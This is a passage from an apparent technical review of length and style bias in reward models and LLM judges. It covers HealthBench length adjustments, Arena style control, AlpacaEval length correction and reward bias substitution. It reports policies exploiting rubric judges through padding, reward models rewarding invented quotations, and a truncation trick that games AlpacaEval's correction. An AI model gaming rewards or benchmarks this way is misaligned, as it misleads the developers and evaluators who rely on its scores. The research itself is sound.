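Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which raises that figure to 50%. Grouping added 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six comparisons, most of which used a single run of each method.

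Dropping criteria mainly slows the decline. The best HealthBench score during training was 31.5% with dropping and 31.2% without, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained almost nothing from the method. Finding that moment normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They measured how likely the policy was, without the rubric, to produce the answers it would write when given the rubric. Under the weak verifier, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores.

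The method doesn't change what the rubric rewards on average, because every criterion is equally likely to be dropped. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the gains show that the policy exploited GPT-4o-mini less, but not whether people would prefer its answers.

### Whether length is the fault or a symptom

The main evidence that length is a symptom comes from the run with half the maximum length. Its answers were 42% shorter than those from the ordinary sum, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Replacing the sum with one overall score recovered more than ten points while shortening answers by only about 9%. If length were the main fault, halving the maximum length should have raised appropriateness more than replacing the sum did.

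The test didn't completely rule out length as a cause. The shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the length of the untrained model's, and an emergency referral can get lost in an answer that long. The sum with a strong penalty for drift produced answers of 4,100 characters and kept appropriateness at 49.3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to the model having nearly stopped learning, and the model's small gain in coverage supports this explanation. But ProRubric with a milder penalty kept nearly half of its gain in coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters and an appropriateness of 48.0. No run combined the ordinary sum's full gain in coverage with answers as short as the untrained model's, so nobody has separated the effects of coverage and length at that length.

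FORK's results fit less well with the idea that length itself is the problem. Its answers were 45% longer than the untrained model's, and the judge rated them less concise but still preferred them 68% of the time. The judge also rated them more complete than the 9,195-character answers that the ordinary sum produced. Extra length seems to have been acceptable when it added information the reader could use.

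Length is therefore mostly a symptom of a reward that credits additions and barely penalises padding, errors or failure to reach a decision. It becomes a fault itself when the reader has to find one urgent sentence among a hundred others. OpenAI now penalises long answers when it reports HealthBench scores, which should discourage padding, but a penalty on length alone gives a model no information about which sentence to keep.

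Someone still has to decide what a useful answer must say. Physicians decided this for the question about a baby with a fever when they wrote HealthBench's shared criteria, and the judges in these experiments applied those criteria thousands of times at little cost. The judges were models, however, and no team had doctors or patients compare the finished answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded appropriateness, agreed with physicians' verdicts slightly less often than physicians agreed with one another, and did worst on criteria about complex responses. A rubric can apply an expert's judgement to a million answers, but it can also reward formatting if its criteria call for it. RubricHub's criteria, which language models wrote, included a titled section and a numbered list for the answer to a question about a child's age.

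## Whether length and style can be subtracted from a score

A developer who can't pay for careful checking can still estimate how much of a score comes from length and subtract it, using only the lengths of the answers and the judgements they already have. Leaderboard operators make this correction when they rank models. Developers apply it to rewards, or change the training data or the training formula to get the same effect.

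A word count doesn't separate padding from useful content, so every correction for length must assume how much of longer answers' advantage is undeserved. Most assume that all of it is.

### AlpacaEval without the length term

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to verdicts that the LLM judge had already given. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the model beats the baseline on instruction *x* is

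$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline. ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the effect of length. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, the team dropped the length term and averaged the resulting win probabilities over all 805 instructions.

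Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring instruction difficulty, the model wins about 57% of comparisons with the length term and 38% without it.

The correction made the leaderboard much harder to game. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be detailed rather than concise had raised its win rate by about 41 points, but it raised the corrected rate by only about 10, from 41.9% to 51.6%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail had put it well ahead of the June version of GPT-4, but after the correction the two were nearly tied, at 30.3% and 30.2%. Asking for detail still raised Claude's corrected rate by five points, either because the correction was incomplete or because the detailed answers were better.

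The rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena didn't yet correct for style, and its voters liked long answers too, so the higher correlation suggests that the LLM judge had overvalued length relative to Arena's voters. It doesn't show whether the voters overvalued length as well.

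Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The team then added a mild penalty that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length second, which reduced the figure to 12.2%. Real developers are unlikely to submit truncated answers, but the same weakness affects honest entries, because the regression has to predict how a longer version of a short answer would have done when no such version exists.

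A later paper, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, reports that even without truncation, one small model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the word limit in the prompt.

### Style control on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post in which Li and colleagues introduced style control, applies the same idea to human votes. They added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative to the total:

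$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

An answer of 520 tokens is therefore only 0.02 longer than one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens is 0.33 longer than one of 20. They then normalised these values so that the coefficients could be compared with one another:

| Terms in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
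| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, an answer that is one normalised unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of votes. Arena multiplies Bradley–Terry scores by about 174, so the extra length adds 43 points. Suppose model A's answers are one unit longer than model B's, but B's Bradley–Terry score would be 0.15 higher than A's if length had no effect. A wins 52.5% of votes and scores 17 points higher than B. Subtracting the 0.249 for length puts B 26 points ahead.

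Lists appear more than three times as influential when the formula leaves out length, because answers with lists tend to be long and the list coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The length coefficient probably includes some of the effect of quality in the same way. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

The 2024 correction moved some models a long way. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. These changes fit the experience of many users, and the post opens with the question of why GPT-4o mini had ranked so high and Claude so low despite that experience.

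The 2025 version also controlled for emojis and tone. Tone can't be counted like emojis, so Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the new ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which might well be a bias. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that this happens with prompts like "Roast me". An insulting answer to that prompt follows the instruction, so if the formula subtracts the benefit of its tone, it removes some of the credit for doing what the user asked.

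Scale AI's leaderboard can adjust scores for formatting, which seems right, and for loading time, which is harder to defend. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, ranked low and often returned plain text because of how their programming interface worked. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. A developer could fix the formatting with a line of instructions, so it makes sense to discount it. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. That version is slow because it reasons before it answers, and in Scale AI's data such versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts. The control can therefore remove some of the benefit of the reasoning along with any preference for slowness.

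### When better answers are longer

In an earlier example, labelers who cared only about accuracy chose the longer answer 58% of the time, because the more accurate answer was the longer one in 60% of pairs. Suppose a developer sees the 58%, concludes that the data are biased, and subtracts the corresponding Bradley–Terry gap of 0.32 from the longer answer's score in every pair.

Whether this helps depends on how well the reward model can recognise accuracy from the text:

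| How often the reward model recognises the more accurate answer | Extra reward for being longer | After subtracting 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.32 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| 95% | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.32 |

The deduction for length is exactly right for a reward model that can't recognise accuracy at all. It does the most damage to a model that always can, because that model was unbiased before the developer applied the deduction and now penalises long answers for being long.

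A correction can become outdated as reward models improve, even if the data stay the same. Fein and colleagues may have found something like this. Several newer reward models, trained on data curated to discourage verbosity, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

To choose the right deduction for length, the developer needs to know how the reward model scores pairs of responses that differ only in length. Ordinary preference data can't show this, because the responses differ in content as well as length.

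### Length-adjusted HealthBench scores

OpenAI has a more direct way to estimate the effect of length on its medical benchmarks. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains, the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the change in score. This is better than comparing different models, since a model that writes more may also know more. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the adjustment as a formula:

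$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here *s* is the original score and ℓ is the length of the answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain some. On a scale of 0 to 100, each additional 500 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its Hard version and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers use by clinicians.

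OpenAI recalculated its HealthBench scores for five models:

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first to last when scores are adjusted for length, because its answers averaged 2,222 characters over the limit, which cost it 13.3 points. Short answers can gain points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, whose answers averaged 1,724 characters, rose from 47.9 to 49.6. This brought it level with GPT-5.1 Instant, which had scored almost three points more before the adjustment.

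The adjustment can also reverse the ranking of two companies' models. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.21. Their responses averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters. Reversing the formula gives unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so the adjustment turned a slight lead for KMed-31B, the smaller developer's model, into a 16-point deficit.

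Whether that is fair depends on what the extra 2,400 characters contained. A model set to be more verbose adds facts, warnings and advice as well as padding, and OpenAI's line measures their combined effect. The adjustment therefore removes whatever an OpenAI model would typically gain by writing more, deserved or not. It is a reasonable way to stop developers from raising their scores just by making their models more verbose, but a less reliable guide to which model a patient or doctor would find more useful.

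*MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system of several AI agents, makes a similar criticism. Valid clinical answers in its data were often 2,000 to 3,000 characters long, while the system's own averaged 4,383. When the researchers told the system to write less, its score rose with GPT-5.4 as the grader and fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the effect of shortening depends on the grader, a fixed penalty per character can't be right for both. *MDIA* recommends checking with clinicians how length relates to quality, and exempting references from the penalty where they make an answer easier to check. Under the present formula, 800 characters of references lower a HealthBench Professional score by 2.4 points, regardless of the references' quality.

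A straight-line correction for length is also a problem at extreme lengths. The summed rubric reward in the previous section produced answers averaging 11,700 characters, which would lose 58 points on HealthBench. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers gained less and less information as they grew, so the benefit of length probably levels off too. If it does, the correction subtracts more from very long answers than their length added.

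The size of the length penalty also depends on the rubric's criteria. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on, the penalty for 500 characters is only 0.20 points, about a twentieth of the penalty on the Hard version. This is partly because the models already score around 95 there and have little left to gain. The small penalty also fits the evidence that extra material helped answers meet long lists of specific criteria but did little to help them meet the ones physicians shared.

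### Penalties and fitted curves

The simplest way to correct a reward for length is to subtract a fixed amount for every token or character. In an earlier example, the reward rose by 0.002 per token, which moved the average answer from 300 tokens to 700. Subtracting 0.002 per token would cancel that rise and leave the average at 300.

Suppose useful content accounts for a quarter of that 0.002. The right deduction is then 0.0015, and the average answer should grow to 400 tokens. Subtracting the full 0.002 removes 100 useful tokens from the average answer, and subtracting 0.003 leaves it at only 100 tokens. Training amplifies small errors in the penalty, as it does small biases in the labels.

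Post-hoc calibration, a method by Huang and colleagues, varies the deduction with length. It uses answers of similar length to estimate the reward expected from an answer's length alone, then subtracts that estimate from the answer's reward. Suppose 200-token answers average 1.0 and 400-token answers average 1.6. A 400-token answer's reward of 1.8 drops to 0.2, and a 200-token answer's reward of 1.3 drops to 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. This ranking is correct if the 0.6 gap between the averages is bias, but wrong if it reflects better content in the longer answers.

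In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared a per-character penalty and this calibration with their own method, which adjusts neurons inside the reward model. They ran 500 examples through the model to find neurons whose activity rose or fell with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, they fix those neurons at their median values, so the neurons can no longer signal whether the answer is long or short. This takes no retraining and affects less than 2% of the neurons.

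The table gives results for FsfairX, one of their two reward models. The first two columns show its accuracy on pairs where the more elaborately styled answer was better and on pairs where the plainer answer was better. The third shows how often it chose the longer answer when labeling new preference data. The last three describe a Llama model trained by DPO on those labels, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

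| Correction | Styled answer better | Plain answer better | Chose longer answer | Length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Per-character penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 41.7% | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 63.4% | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% |

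Calibration nearly reversed FsfairX's scores in the first two columns. The model had been much better at pairs where the styled answer was right, and became much better at pairs where the plain one was. Its overall benchmark average stayed at 71.3%. On a different benchmark, calibration raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so the same penalty can be about right for one set of questions and too large for another. The penalty overshot badly on the second reward model, GRM, which chose the longer answer 55% of the time before calibration and 26% afterwards. The Llama model trained on GRM's penalised labels wrote shorter answers than it had before this training.

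The penalty and the calibration both lowered the trained model's win rate but raised its length-controlled win rate, so whether they helped depends on which rate is used. The controlled rate leaves out whatever the model lost by being brief, so it can't be used to detect when a correction has removed useful content. Many studies of length correction rely on it, which makes their results look better than a reader of the answers might find them.

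Fixing neurons avoided these trade-offs, but for FsfairX mainly because it changed very little. The search selected 0.085% of the neurons, and the reward model chose the longer answer as often as before. For GRM, the search selected 1.7%, and the reward model chose the longer answer 52% of the time, down from 55%. The Llama model trained on GRM's labels then did better on both win rates, but its answers were no shorter, so the improvement must have come from something else. The method also shares the basic difficulty, because a neuron that is more active for long answers may also respond to how completely an answer covers the question, and fixing it removes both signals.

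### Teaching the reward model to ignore length

Developers can also correct the reward model while training it. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, called heads. It trains one to track length and the other to score quality independently of length. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

ODIN measures the link between reward and length as a linear correlation, so it can miss a curved one. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a small separate network to learn the shape of the curve. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased, then train the small network to predict the reward from length alone. Finally, they train the reward model again with a penalty for any correlation with those predictions, alternating between the two networks to keep the curve up to date.

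They compared the methods on conversations in which people had chosen the longer answer 58% of the time. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would get 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. These are the results for the Gemma2 9B model:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter | Overall accuracy | Tokens after DPO | Win rate after DPO |
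|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 267 | 59.8% |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 250 | 60.0% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 214 | 61.2% |
| Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 189 | 61.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because each method lost correct verdicts in the first column but gained them in the second. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is no real loss, since the ordinary model got many of its correct verdicts just by favouring longer responses.

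Results from the trained models support them. With the fitted curve, answers were 29% shorter than with the ordinary reward model and still won slightly more often. The effect was larger with Qwen2.5 7B, where answers shrank from 254 tokens to 174 and the win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. These win rates were not adjusted for length, and the judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers. The gains are therefore much better evidence that a deduction was justified than a length-controlled win rate would be. However, the answers were short conversational replies, and a correction that works for those may not suit a medical question.

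Zhao and colleagues train the reward toward having no correlation with length, but they also doubt this target, because people often prefer detailed answers and some prompts ask for them. For the invented labelers who care only about accuracy, a perfect reward model would score the longer answer higher in 60 of every 100 pairs. It would have to get ten pairs wrong to bring that down to 50.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a reward is unbiased if it wouldn't change when the same answer was made longer or shorter but otherwise kept identical. They can't test this directly because nobody has the longer and shorter versions. Under their assumptions, though, an unbiased reward would have the same distribution at every length, so they sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions.

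If longer answers tend to be better, this comparison treats that as bias. A second version of the method partly avoids this problem by comparing chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. Chosen answers can then be longer on average and still score higher, as long as length makes no difference to the score within each group. In the experiment with the phrase "Yes, you are right.", the share of prompts on which every sampled answer contained the phrase fell from 92.67% to 62.64% with the first version and to 19.78% with the second.

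For length, both versions gave better combinations of win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, although Wang and colleagues show this only in graphs. The second version did worse than the first in a test on film reviews, where the spurious feature was the review's topic. It lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned acting from 72% to 61%, while the first version raised it to 86%.

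### Changing the data or the training formula

A developer can leave the reward model unchanged and balance the data so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time. If the longer answer wins 58 of every 100 pairs, the developer would have to discard 16 of those 58. In the earlier example of a $500,000 contract, that would be $80,000 worth of labels.

Balancing has the same effect as a penalty on a reward model that learns the data well. Discarding 16 of the 58 lowers the odds that the longer answer wins by the same factor whatever the two answers contain, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.32. The table of invented labelers therefore applies here too, and a reward model that measures accuracy perfectly would learn to penalise length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes that Singhal and colleagues tried balancing and other remedies, none of which helped in every setting.

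The training formula can also favour length by itself. In DPO, an answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. That log is a sum over tokens, so small increases add up over a long answer. If training makes each token 1% more likely in a 400-token answer and 2% more likely in a 100-token answer, then with β at 0.1 the long answer's reward is about 0.40 and the short one's is about 0.20, even though the short answer's tokens had twice the percentage increase. Dividing each reward by the answer's number of tokens reverses the order.

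Zhao and colleagues mention two methods that normalise for length in this way, SimPO and SamPO. Both methods fix an arithmetic error without relying on any assumption about the value of long answers, so they are less likely to remove useful content. For the same reason, they can't correct labels that favour long answers.

A third option is to put the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds word limits to the prompts of 3,200 existing preference pairs. If the preferred answer has 300 words and the rejected one has 100, a limit of 200 words makes the shorter answer the preferred one. A limit that both answers meet leaves the original preference in place. The model learns that the right length depends on the request, and nobody has to relabel the pairs.

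In the test, the model had to stay within a word limit and lost automatically if it went over. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time after ordinary DPO and 7.1% of the time after training on word limits, and its win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. With a version of DPO that adds a general length penalty, the rate of exceeding the limit was still 45%. The researchers had to reverse the sign of the penalty in its published formula. Even strong models often went over the limit, including one version of GPT-4 Turbo, which did so in 49% of its answers.

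This approach doesn't subtract anything, so it avoids the question of how much length is worth. But it mostly leaves the model's default length alone. Without a limit in the prompt, the Llama 2 model's answers averaged 220 words, compared with 211 after ordinary DPO. Few people state a word limit when they ask everyday questions, so the developer still has to choose a default. Anthropic used Claude 3's system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation, to ask for short answers to simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. This is sensible advice, but the researchers knew of no systematic test of whether it worked.

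### What a correction costs compared with better labels

Nearly all of these corrections cost little, and none requires a new label from a person. A leaderboard can fit its regression to existing votes. OpenAI had to run its models a few extra times. Zhao and colleagues trained their reward models on a single machine with eight GPUs, using 30,000 existing pairs, and Shinoda and colleagues needed 500 labelled examples. By contrast, having people check every claim in 15,000 comparisons used two-thirds of the $500,000 contract in the earlier example.

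Subtracting a bias from a score takes little work, which helps to explain why developers keep treating the bias as something to remove afterwards. This ease is misleading, because every such correction depends on how much of the advantage of longer answers is deserved, and only careful judgement of the answers can determine that. Developers who assume that none of it is deserved skip that judgement.

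A developer could measure how often experts prefer detailed answers for only about $27,000. A model would write a brief and a detailed answer to each of 1,600 questions, and experts would choose the one they'd rather have. The cost assumes ten minutes a pair at $100 an hour. The result would be accurate to about 2.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a preference for detail as large as the one Arena's voters showed (56%) from no preference. The developer could then set the deduction to remove only the part of the judge's preference that the experts don't share.

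OpenAI already has the people for this trial. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, it works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers. At five minutes each and the same $100 an hour, those reviews would have cost about $5.8 million, and the trial would cost less than half a percent of that. The physicians already assess whether answers are clear, complete and useful. If they also compared brief and detailed versions of the same answer, OpenAI could replace its penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters with one that reflects what extra length is worth to a doctor.

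## Whether a correction removes the bias or moves it

A reward model with exactly the right correction for length still has other faults. It may, for example, overrate answers that sound confident or agree with the user. Shorter answers often sound more confident, so correcting for length can unintentionally make the trained model sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and argue that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it.

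### What else reward models overrate

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for biases besides length. Four of the five were at or near the top of the public rankings at the time, and all five had every bias the team looked for.

The reward models marked down uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, the reward models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They also preferred some positions in a list of options to others, and their scores rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing.

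The team's correction works inside the reward model. To find the part of its internal activity that tracks length, they averaged the activity for long correct answers, did the same for short ones, and took the difference. This gives a direction *p*. Before the reward model computes its score, they remove that direction from its activity *h*:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes everything along that direction. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones, the correction cut the oldest reward model's rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

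The same method worked for hedging and, in some of the models, for position. It failed for agreement with the user, because every version that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. Results for confidence were mixed. Removing the confidence direction entirely raised the correlation between one reward model's preferred confidence level and the correctness of its choices from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork's Llama-based model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so it had removed useful information along with the bias.

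### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A penalty on every word discourages hedging, because "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" is seven words longer than "The answer is". A reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores discourages it further. When any two features tend to occur together in a model's answers, training that changes one can also change the other.

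Once padding no longer raises the reward, a policy can also learn another way to raise it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit which found that Skywork's Llama-based reward model gave higher scores for triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. A stronger language model judged all of these to be faults.

Lamparth and colleagues used that reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds. They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each trivia question, the model had to answer in its own words and give the probability that its answer was right.

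| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy, trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers, as intended, but it also made the model much worse at trivia and slightly more confident. That confidence became less informative. Before, the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 72% of the time, and this fell to 65%. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them.

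"Overconfident" is accurate, but the model's accuracy changed more than its confidence. The gap between its confidence and its trivia accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, with 15 of those 19 points coming from a fall in accuracy and 4 from a rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused that rise. The penalty may have damaged the model's ability to recall facts, with the extra confidence as a side effect.

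The strongest penalty, 8, was also harsher than the problem required. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, partly because the team capped answers at 256 tokens. The penalty of 8 took away 34. The penalty of 4 brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to separate from chance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the unclear result to having only four models per setting. They may be right, since both measures moved in the harmful direction. But the clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their length before training.

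### Telling the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by whether the trained model's answers improved and whether the model changed on some other feature that shouldn't count.

| Answers become | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Neither better nor worse | No effect | Substitution |
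| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the penalty of 8 as harmful substitution. A penalty can overcorrect because it is too large, which a developer can fix by reducing it, or because length carried useful information, which a smaller penalty won't fix. Testing penalties of several sizes shows which is the cause.

The strength of a length correction can also determine whether a model's answers become too short or too long. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes four training runs on mathematics that differed only in the strength of the length correction in the reward. Without the correction, the reward favored short answers, and answers became 35% shorter. With the full correction, they became 34% longer. The two intermediate strengths changed length by −4% and +13%. The paper treats changes in both directions as exploitation of the reward, since neither made answers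 more correct.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, which takes much less compute than training a policy with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The trained policy writes different answers, in which length may correlate with different features.

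Their proof uses an example that is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy matters to the reader. In the test set the three are unrelated. A correction removes the reward for length and leaves the other two alone, so it looks perfect. The developer then trains on the corrected reward with β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, at 1. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, average length falls by one standard deviation. The other features change by minus their correlation with length in the starting model's answers:

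| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every test score is the same. Only the starting model differs. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model.

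In the third row, the reward for confidence never changed. This starting model hedges more when it writes more, so rewarding length had been keeping its confidence down, and the correction stopped that. Confidence rises in this example only because of its correlation with length, not because training applies a fixed amount of pressure that has to shift to another feature.

Tests that compare only rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every gap between scores, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order. But training on those scores moves the policy only half as far, because halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example, answers would grow by 200 tokens instead of 400.

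The proof has limits. When the test set is the starting model's own answers, a developer who knows β can predict the trained policy's behaviour by giving more weight to the answers that training will favor. But this works badly when training favors answers that the starting model almost never writes, such as the 700-token answers in that example, which were about one in 30,000. Test scores can also be useful even when they aren't proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated at 0.75 with the performance of best-of-N selection and at 0.61 with that of PPO.

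### A published correction, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for this gap in post-hoc calibration, Huang and colleagues' method of subtracting the part of the reward that an answer's length predicts. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model, then used each of the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study to pick the best answer, with and without the correction.

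Across answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model choosing among 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt, so the next table gives the correlation within prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers against those the uncorrected reward model chose. "Direction removed" is Fein and colleagues' method.

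| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
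| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the correlation between length and reward within prompts was stronger than before for three of the five reward models, and shorter answers now scored higher. On school maths problems, the correlation was stronger for four of the five, but longer answers scored higher.

Correcting for length can move the bias instead of removing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose answers to lookups average 100 tokens and a reward of 1, while analyses average 500 tokens and a reward of 3. A line fitted to reward against length across all the answers rises by about 0.5 per 100 tokens, mostly because the two kinds of request differ. Among answers to the same prompt, an extra 100 tokens adds only 0.1. Subtracting the line removes the overall correlation but leaves a net penalty of 0.4 per extra 100 tokens when comparing answers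 to the same prompt. If harder maths problems get longer answers and lower rewards, the line slopes downward, and subtracting it favors longer answers.

The mistake did little harm in most cases. The calibrated win rates were all within two points of 50%, and the largest loss was 3.6 points of maths accuracy for AllenAI's reward model.

The comparison also favors the testers' own method, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and built the method by comparing long and short answers to the same question, which is close to what the new test measures. They do report that it failed on AllenAI's reward model, where it did worse than calibration on AlpacaEval. On maths it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the weakest of the five models.

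### Thirty papers on corrections

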